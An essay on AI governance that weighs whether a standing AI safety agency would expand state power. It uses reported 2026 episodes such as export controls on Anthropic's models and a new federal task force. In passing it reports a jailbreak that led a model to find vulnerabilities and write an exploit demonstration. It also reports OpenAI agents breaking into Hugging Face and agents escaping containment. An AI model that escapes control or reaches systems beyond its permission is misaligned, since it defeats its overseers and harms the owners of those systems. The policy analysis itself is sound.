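Companies had the same obligations as before Biden's order, but the president's power had not shrunk, because the Act remained in force and a later president could make the same demand. Presidents already had that power before the order, so the order added at most an example of a new way to use it.

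### The June 2026 controls

Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models in late May, and the White House had invited company heads to the ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that he cancelled the signing after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and his former AI adviser David Sacks, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's maximum period of early access to new models from 90 days to 30.

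Under the White House's June order, developers may let federal agencies examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from citing the order as their authority to require a licence, but it does not stop them from citing another authority.

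On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations doing defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both versions for everyone. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. If so, the worldwide outage was partly Anthropic's choice, though the letter left it few other options.

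The letter followed a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Public reporting at the time made the discovery sound worse. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarizes it as a way to access the model's unrestricted abilities, including finding previously unknown flaws.

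Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. The technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Three of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration of an attack.

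Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it was losing business while the controls lasted. But anyone with the Amazon report and access to the other models could repeat them, and the government published no evidence of its own. Lutnick also approved Fable 5 for release less than three weeks later with one main technical change, an improved classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests). Either the original fault was modest or the repair was very good. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

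The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again, as well as foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of organizations at around 100. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

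The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, but did not order it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. Two days later OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. Altman had told his staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but it had just seen the government use a letter to shut out a competitor's users. OpenAI launched the model publicly in July, as DW reported.

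### Whether using a model is an export

The letter to Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department fairly regularly sends these letters to sellers of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers in China. A public rule often follows. The letter to Anthropic named no customer and applied to everyone who was not a citizen or lawful resident of the United States.

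Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but that worry does not explain why someone like a Canadian accountant would need a licence.

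A more basic difficulty is that Anthropic's model never left the country. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, American law treats the release as an export to the engineer's home country, known as a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user receives no such technology, because the user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. The department itself had told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the internet was not an export.

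The government could reply that a rival can copy a model through its answers. In distillation, a developer asks someone else's model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the finished product, which is also possible and which the deemed-export rule does not restrict. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may well be easier. But distillation requires bulk access, so it would justify limits on heavy users much better than a ban on asking the model one question.

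Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote use of controlled items. The bill suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks this power, although legislators sometimes write a power into law only to settle whether it already exists.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the letter struck down. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Courts often decline to rule on an order that is no longer in force, though they can make an exception when the government is likely to repeat it. Courts may therefore never review an emergency control that is withdrawn quickly.

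Members of Congress objected to the procedure more than to the purpose. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained about policy being made through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler said that the American institute carries out the government's own assessments of frontier models. However, the institute's tests reportedly had little effect on the decision.

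Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in a statute. Altman's objection was more libertarian. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," he wrote in a post quoted in the Hindustan Times article *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

### What went and what stayed

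The episode passed through Higgs's five stages in about a month. Before the crisis, the department had been withdrawing from the field, and in May 2025 it rescinded a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that would have controlled exports of model weights. Expansion came with the letter of 12 June, and the controls stayed at full strength for two weeks. Retrenchment began with the trusted organizations on 26 June and ended with the release of GPT-5.6. Any ratchet effect is the difference between the situation after July and what would have existed without the crisis.

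| Power or duty | What became of it | Likely position without the June crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for foreign nationals to use Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Withdrawn on 30 June | No licence |
| Government approval of GPT-5.6's first customers | Ended with the public launch in July | Possibly something similar, since the 2 June order covers the choice of trusted partners |
| Early government access to Anthropic's models | Continues, with more promised | Much of it, under older agreements |
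| Anthropic's undertakings on security and future releases | No announced end date | Probably weaker |
| The claim that giving access to a model can be an export | Kessler still relied on it in July | No such claim |

Anthropic's commitments to the government are the clearest remnant of the controls. In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". In its own, more detailed account, Anthropic promised to give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its staff working alongside the government's testers. It also promised to notify officials of serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government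 research.

Lutnick obtained these promises while he could keep Anthropic's best models off the market. The bargain resembles the voting model that Beetsma and colleagues used for post-war taxes, because the emergency changed what would happen if nobody agreed. Without the controls, Anthropic could have refused new terms and kept selling both models, but under the controls, refusing meant it could sell only its older ones. A control that lasted eighteen days could therefore produce commitments that had no expiry date and would not appear in any measure of federal spending or regulation.

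But much of what Anthropic promised was not new. It had worked with federal testers for nearly two years and had spent ten weeks helping the government develop the approach in the June order. It also wanted regulation. The crisis probably accounts for only a small part of what it promised, and nobody can measure that part without knowing what Anthropic would have offered otherwise.

The claim of authority over access could matter more in the long run. No court has upheld it, so it is a weaker precedent than the draft or the internment, but it has changed what companies expect. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to find out which of their foreign employees could access a frontier model, directly or through other software, and to prepare for controls on other developers' models.

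Kessler explicitly connected the letter to the voluntary order. When asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" and can restrict a model whose developer bypasses the voluntary process. The order's text had not changed, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer now had to consider what had happened to Anthropic. This is much better evidence of informal pressure than critics had in 2024, when The Federalist relied on a Google paper's mention of Biden's order.

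It is less clear that the pressure will spread to speech. Adam Thierer warned on the day Trump signed the June order that open-ended orders of this kind could give officials control over many aspects of AI, "including content-related matters". But everything the government is known to have asked of Anthropic and OpenAI in June concerned cybersecurity and who could use the models. The list of approved customers is more worrying for anyone who fears industrial policy. An official who decides which hundred organizations may use the best available model can favour one bank or software company over another without censoring anything. The June order provides for choosing such partners again.

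The export control bureau also asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, an increase of 147 per cent. This may not be a case of a bureau using a crisis to grow, since agencies draft budget requests months ahead and most of this bureau's work concerns chips and other goods. According to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies cited by S&P Global, the bureau had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. A bureau asking for much more money while doing less of a core task is relevant to Niskanen's theory of bureaucracy, whether or not AI prompted the request.

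The bureau controls exports of products ranging from machine tools to microchips and is not an AI safety agency. Its powers over AI models came from a 2018 law that does not mention extinction. The controls are therefore evidence of how a government behaves when it fears a frontier model, but poor evidence of what a specialist testing institute would do with its own powers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

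The June crisis began with a reported weakness and no known victim. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models, and the federal government responded with a voluntary agreement and a committee. If governments expanded in proportion to the danger, the July break-in would have led to stronger controls than the June crisis did.

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the one-page document commits the companies to internal controls that monitor models during training and use, a team that checks whether those controls work, outside audits, and board oversight. The controls are meant to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access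 to systems they were not supposed to reach, as happened at Hugging Face. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no official can fine a company for breaking it.

On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. All four already had other jobs. The Force will review how agencies learn of AI breaches and jailbreaks, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better. It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the role the federal government should play.

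The president's instructions to the Force concern competition as much as safety. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview that AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) quotes. He argued that being first would make the country better able to handle the risks. That is a possible approach to safety, but it gives the Force little reason to recommend anything that slows American developers.

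Higgs can explain a crisis that fails to enlarge government by pointing to ideology, as he did for the depression of the 1890s. Good evidence of the administration's beliefs predates the attack, including its rescission of the rule on model weights and its repeated promises not to burden the industry. But the same officials had imposed the June controls a month earlier. Ideology explains both decisions only if these officials believed that the state could properly control foreign access to American technology but should leave an American company's internal failures to the company. That is a fair description of this administration, though it would have been harder to give in May, before either decision.

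The tools available to the government may explain as much. An export licence can keep foreigners from using a model, but it does little about agents that escape from a developer's own tests, because those tests have no foreign customer. The government had no power it could use as quickly to control how OpenAI ran its experiments. Its relations with the two companies may also have mattered. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that this led some observers to suspect the government of singling out the company. That suspicion is hard to confirm, and the June request to OpenAI is some evidence against it.

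New government bodies did follow the attack. The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, its functions include coordinating criminal and civil cases, recommending enforcement priorities, and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an investigation involving AI or bring charges. Its members come from existing parts of the department, so it changes the department's organization more than its size or powers. Its link with Hugging Face is also loose, because the memorandum focuses on foreign governments, criminal gangs and fraud.

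The new task force also absorbed an older one, which the Attorney General had set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. The older task force stemmed from Trump's December 2025 order against state regulation, which the law firm Lathrop GPM treats as a companion to the June order. Part of the federal apparatus set up after the attack therefore exists to reduce government control of AI, at least by states.

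State law is a better place to look for a ratchet. States such as Illinois passed laws on audits of AI developers, and a duty in a statute lasts until legislators repeal it, unlike a promise in the accord. It is unclear whether the attack caused these laws, because state bills can spend months in committee, and a bill signed after a crisis may have been written before it. In September 2025, well before any agent attacked Hugging Face, California enacted a law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. To find the crisis's effect, a historian would have to compare what the bills contained before and after July.

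The federal response could still grow. Kessler said in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. Clayton may also allow the companies to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows this arrangement well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a private body that writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it. A similar organization for AI would need no large agency and little public money, but if developers had to join in order to do business, membership would be about as compulsory as a licence.

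## Whether the objection defeats the case for an agency

Even if critics are right that an AI safety agency will probably overreach, it doesn't follow that the state should do without one. Police forces abuse their powers every year, yet most libertarians who accept a state at all would keep the police. To make the case against creating the agency, a critic also has to show that its overreach will do more harm than the agency prevents, or that creating it is wrong whatever the balance of harm.

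### The cost of a permanent agency

A ratchet makes an agency more expensive because the public may go on paying for it long after it has stopped being useful. Suppose the agency costs c a year, people discount future costs at a rate r, and the agency has the same chance h of closing each year. Its expected cost in today's money is then

c / (r + h).

Discounting and the chance of closure enter the formula in the same way, because a payment counts for less if it is distant or may never happen.

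As an illustration, let c be $2 billion, which is more than a hundred times what the American institute had in 2026 and leaves room for substantial creep. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the agency costs about $67 billion if it never closes and about $15 billion if h is 10 per cent. Lewis's count of closures suggests that it is too pessimistic to assume the agency will never close, though its functions may continue indefinitely.

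The US Department of Transportation already values small reductions in the risk of death at $14.2 million per statistical life, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of a million people is worth $14.2 million. At that rate, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $4,800 trillion. The table shows how much the agency would have to reduce the probability of a catastrophe, in total over its lifetime, to cover its cost. It leaves out deaths abroad, future generations and the delay before any benefit arrives.

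| Catastrophe | Cut needed if the agency never closes | Cut needed if h is 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| One million American deaths | 1 in 210 | 1 in 920 |
| The death of everyone in the United States | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 310,000 |

The answer changes by a factor of about four depending on whether the agency ever closes, and by a factor of 340 depending on the size of the catastrophe.

Even the factor of four overstates the importance of permanence, because an agency that has closed prevents nothing. If the danger lasts as long as the agency does, a higher yearly chance of closing, h, reduces benefits and costs in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Permanence matters when the danger ends before the agency does. If the danger ends after ten years, for example, an agency that never closes must produce benefits worth about 3.9 times its yearly cost in each of those years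 to break even, compared with about 1.4 times for an agency with a 10 per cent chance of closing each year.

Growth can add more to an agency's cost than permanence does. If the permanent agency's annual cost rises by 2 per cent a year, its present cost is $200 billion instead of $67 billion, and if the annual cost rises as fast as the discount rate, the total has no limit. With a 10 per cent yearly chance of closure, the same 2 per cent growth adds only about $2.8 billion to the present cost. A critic who fears both creep and a ratchet therefore has a stronger case than one who fears either alone.

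### The inputs that decide the result

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much to spend on all efforts to reduce the risk, giving no weight to future generations. He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. In his central case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. The best policy would then be to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade.

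Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in 33.1 per cent of the runs it was zero. He derives a rough test for when zero is right, which multiplies the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate by the number of years available and by what removing that risk is worth in years of income. If the result is below 1, society should spend nothing. The central case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, which is 3. The result would fall to 0.6 if spending were a fifth as effective, or to 0.3 if the starting risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

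The 33.1 per cent depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that spending would be a waste. The spending he considers also covers every way of reducing the risk, and a federal agency may not be the best one. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption a year, even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates. But that figure is for eliminating the danger completely, which no agency can do.

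The case for an agency therefore depends mostly on how much it would lower the risk. Nobody has measured that reduction or the loss of liberty. If the agency's spread did harm equal to 1 per cent of national income every year, permanently, the present value of that harm would be nearly $10 trillion at Jones's figure of $85,000 of GDP per head. To justify it, the agency would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points, a fifth of the risk in his central case.

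These sums don't help a critic who fears, as Broughel does, that AI policy could end in a worldwide tyranny. He has to compare how much the agency lowers the chance of extinction with how much it raises the chance of tyranny. A testing office probably has a very small effect on both, and pointing out how terrible tyranny or extinction would be does not show which effect is larger.

The agency should also get credit only for what it adds to the deterrence courts already provide. Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* why lawsuits deter catastrophes poorly. If someone used an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage, the company, which he values at $800 billion, would be insolvent before it had paid for it all. Damage beyond what a company is worth gives it no further reason to be careful. A law requiring insurance would help with smaller disasters, but no insurer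 could pay for one of that size.

### Whether founding the agency wrongs anyone

Many libertarians would reject this arithmetic from the start. If rights limit what anyone may do, an official may not silence a law-abiding person merely because the total benefit is large. But founding an agency does not itself silence anyone, since someone would have to decide later to misuse it.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick considered the principle that an act is not wrong if it is harmless unless someone makes a further major decision to do wrong. On that principle, legislators who set up a testing office do nothing wrong, even if they expect a future minister to turn it against his critics, and only the minister is to blame if he does. Nozick noticed that the principle would also protect a person who publishes the plans of a particular bank's alarm system,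 though most people would say that this person shares the blame if the bank is then burgled.

Libertarians who accept state action against AI developers have a special reason to be careful with the principle that a later person's decision clears those who made it possible. A model that can help design a pathogen kills nobody until a user decides to make one, so if the principle clears legislators, it clears the developer too. The case for restraining developers would then cover only models that escape control by themselves. The critic is at least right that if developers do wrong by supplying a dangerous tool to people who will predictably misuse it, legislators may also do wrong by supplying a dangerous agency to politicians who will predictably misuse it.

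But legislators, like developers, can argue that the risk they impose is not substantial. Anyone who founds a police force can be certain that some officer will one day arrest an innocent person. Founding it still wrongs nobody if the force protects the public and its founders take reasonable care over its powers and supervision. An office that can only test models and publish results needs little of this care, because a politician who wanted to use it to control speech would first have to obtain another power. An agency that could seize model weights and declare an emergency, like the one in the draft bill that alarmed The Federalist, is much closer to the alarm plans.

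Founding an agency would be wrong in itself if its founders meant it as the first step towards censorship, or if its mandate already authorized the overreach. The rights objection is therefore strong against broad mandates and sweeping powers but weak against a narrow testing office. Ball, who considers himself mostly libertarian, gives national defence as a main reason for having a state at all. Someone who accepts an army for that reason has already accepted the purpose of an agency confined to preventing mass death, though not necessarily that it would be useful.

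### Legislating before a crisis

Higgs's theory is about what governments do in an emergency, when the public demands action and nobody stops to set limits. People usually cite it against new agencies, but anyone who believes it has a reason to settle the state's powers over AI before an emergency happens.

Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, expects Congress to pass little for long periods and then a great deal at once. "Maybe nothing will happen for a while," he told Transformer, until some incident frightens or injures people. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments use the quiet period to build the ability to regulate AI, while mostly not regulating it yet. The proposed measures include reporting duties for developers, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, and a reserve corps of private experts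 for emergencies. Recruiting specialists and setting up secure testing take years. The paper argues that a government that starts only when the danger is obvious may regulate both harshly and incompetently, hurting the industry without protecting the public.

Winter and Bullock would let governments spend an almost unlimited amount on this. They think a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing would still be worth the money, because the other 5 per cent could improve the most important transition in history. This holds only if the measure has no comparable chance of doing harm. If it also had a 5 per cent chance of giving a future government a means of oppression, the high stakes alone would no longer justify it. They seem to recognize the problem, because they deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list, having watched the Pentagon use powers meant for foreign adversaries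 and wartime against Anthropic. They regard that as punishment for the company's position in a contract negotiation.

Ball reaches a similar conclusion, though he is much less enthusiastic about government. He says that libertarians who deny the catastrophic risks can at best delay government involvement a little, since national security officials will not ignore models that can serve as weapons. He would rather have people who distrust the state define its role before those officials do. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, he treats the June 2026 controls as the kind of improvisation that happens when no rules exist. By contrast, a law like the one governing the Food and Drug Administration restrains the government as well as the industry. The agency may refuse a drug only for reasons listed in a statute, must explain its refusal in writing, and faces appeals.

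The June controls are weak evidence for building capacity, because the American institute already existed and had apparently tested the model, and the administration improvised anyway. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and several business leaders. A larger institute might have been harder to ignore. The British institute appears to have more influence within its government, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. But more testers would not have given Anthropic a written explanation or a right of appeal, so the episode supports Ball's case for procedural law more than the case for a bigger agency.

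The quiet period may also be over. After several AI agents escaped containment in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, where Bullock also works, called for mandatory incident reporting and for response capabilities "in place before the next major incident". Congress would now be legislating between crises, in calmer conditions than during a crisis but not in what Higgs called normality.

### What a standing agency makes possible

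Ball also wrote one of the best accounts of how a narrow agency could expand, in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*. It discusses SB 1047, a California bill that at the time would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive safety certificates from developers. He imagines that few catastrophic models appear, so the staff have little to do and want to prove their worth. Parents begin homeschooling their children with AI, which alarms the teachers' unions. The division has no authority over schooling, but it knows the models and holds the developers' paperwork. Under pressure from legislators, it re-examines the certificates and finds one inadequate. A lawsuit follows, and the legislators reward the division with more staff and wider powers.

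The story doesn't depend on a crisis. It combines creep with redirection, since outsiders apply the pressure and the staff have their own reasons to give way. The story is hypothetical, and California never tested it because the governor vetoed the bill. One of Ball's readers replied that without such a division, politicians facing an AI scandal would pass a new law in the middle of a moral panic, and that it would probably be broader.

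Winter and Bullock discuss the same fear, that regulators given a power will start finding reasons to use it. They answer that testing and information-gathering are not easily abused, and that elected officials should supervise the agencies. The first answer is fairly convincing for a body that cannot give orders. The second is weak, because elected officials and their appointees made every large change to the American institute's purpose. Closer White House supervision would have made those changes easier. Oversight by judges, or a duty to publish results, would be a better safeguard.

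Another reason for caution is that, in Higgs's own account, Congress granted the power to seize the railroads while the country was still at peace. His theory supports setting limits in calm times more than it supports granting powers then.

The two sides disagree about how much liberty would be lost after a crisis if an agency already existed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a crisis has an even chance of happening, and an improvised response would permanently reduce liberty by 10 units. Without an agency, the expected loss is 5. An agency reduces liberty by 2 units whether or not the crisis comes. If preparation reduces the loss after a crisis to 5, the expected total loss is 4.5, and the agency is better for liberty. If the agency also gives politicians a convenient tool, so that the loss after a crisis falls only to 7, the expected total is 5.5, and the country would be freer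 without it. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and past wars are a poor guide because governments fought them with much larger bodies than a testing office.

Ball also doubts acting early because he thinks government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that the people should have an impulse first and the government should then respond to it. This is a reasonable view of most policy, including most AI policy. It fails for extinction, because no public would be left to react, and it is doubtful for any disaster that kills millions before a legislature can meet.

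Expiry dates and narrow statutes would weaken the objection without removing it. An expiry date raises h and makes supporters win a new vote. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that statutes cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses, which would help keep a regulator away from a family that teaches with a chatbot. But narrow wording goes out of date. SB 1047 covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, which is close to the power over thresholds that worried Ball in California. A later legislature could also repeal any limit, but it could equally create a broad agency from nothing, so the only remaining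 objection is that expanding an existing agency is easier.

### Regulation that raises the risk

The comparison so far has assumed that an agency makes catastrophe less likely. The blogger 1a3orn disputes this in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, which tells four short stories about heavy regulation going wrong.

- A safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities. Her manager makes her work instead on its trouble recognizing faces with tattoos or piercings, because the regulator will not approve the model until she fixes it.
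- A regulator refuses computing power for a harmless study of how models work, but approves requests from military contractors, whose plans fit its forms.
- The United States shuts its AI laboratories after a frightening film, and the research moves to countries that care less about safety.
- A licensing law forbids the most useful openly available models, and a few giant companies end up controlling the economy.

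1a3orn calls the stories archetypes, and some are mutually exclusive, so they are not evidence of how often regulation backfires. The first story is the most plausible for an office like the American or British institute. Developers have a limited number of safety researchers, and if an institute tests thoroughly for hacking but barely for deception, those researchers may spend their time preparing for the hacking tests. Mission creep would make this worse, because work on a chatbot's political balance would take time away from work on whether it can escape control.

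The stories about foreign research and giant companies apply only if there is a ban or a licensing requirement. A test that developers may refuse gives them little reason to move abroad. The danger is real for stricter rules, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds that firms may design around rules in ways that preserve the risk and make it harder to see. Winter and Bullock, who favour more government capacity, doubt that restricting innovation in democracies would reduce the long-term danger, since authoritarian states would almost certainly continue innovating.

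Delay could be dangerous even without foreign rivals. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes research in which faster technological progress lowers existential risk because it brings safety sooner. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell on a "time of perils", when a society is advanced enough to destroy itself but too poor to spend enough on protection. Such a society may do better to get through this period quickly. The argument holds only if faster progress improves safety more than it adds to the danger, and anyone who thinks safety research is already falling behind will expect the opposite.

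If regulation raises the risk, the high value of the lives at stake counts against the agency. A rise of 1 in 72,000 in the chance that everyone in the country dies would do $67 billion of harm, not counting the agency's spending. High stakes are therefore a reason to create an agency only if there are separate grounds for thinking it would make people safer.

### An agency too weak to help

Supporters of regulation often worry instead that the agency is too weak. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the American institute. A body this weak is hard to oppose on grounds of cost. At $15 million a year, the present value of its cost would be $500 million even if it never closed, and cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten million would justify that. It would do harm mainly by giving false comfort, if legislators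 thought the problem was solved or a developer presented a test as official approval. That could well happen, though it would be difficult to prove.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, describes the government as "playing catch-up" with a handful of companies that hold most of the expertise. CNAS (2025) expects voluntary information-sharing to become less adequate as the companies have more to lose from openness. Compulsory sharing is the obvious remedy, but a later politician could misuse any power that would let an agency act on what it learns, such as the power to demand documents or delay a release. Changes that reassure people who think the agency is too weak will therefore usually alarm people who think it is too dangerous.

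The two sides have less reason to disagree about distraction. If an office moves two of its ten testers to political bias, it loses a fifth of its work on catastrophe, which is bad for safety whatever the effect on speech. Both should want the staff to stay on weapons, hacking and loss of control.

Where to put the office is harder to agree on. The bill to establish the American institute by statute calls for a study of moving it out of NIST, and some legislators have considered the departments of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote growth can conflict with safety. A security department would have less reason to advertise American AI, but moving the testers there would bring them closer to the officials Ball fears most, those who might want to keep the best models for themselves.
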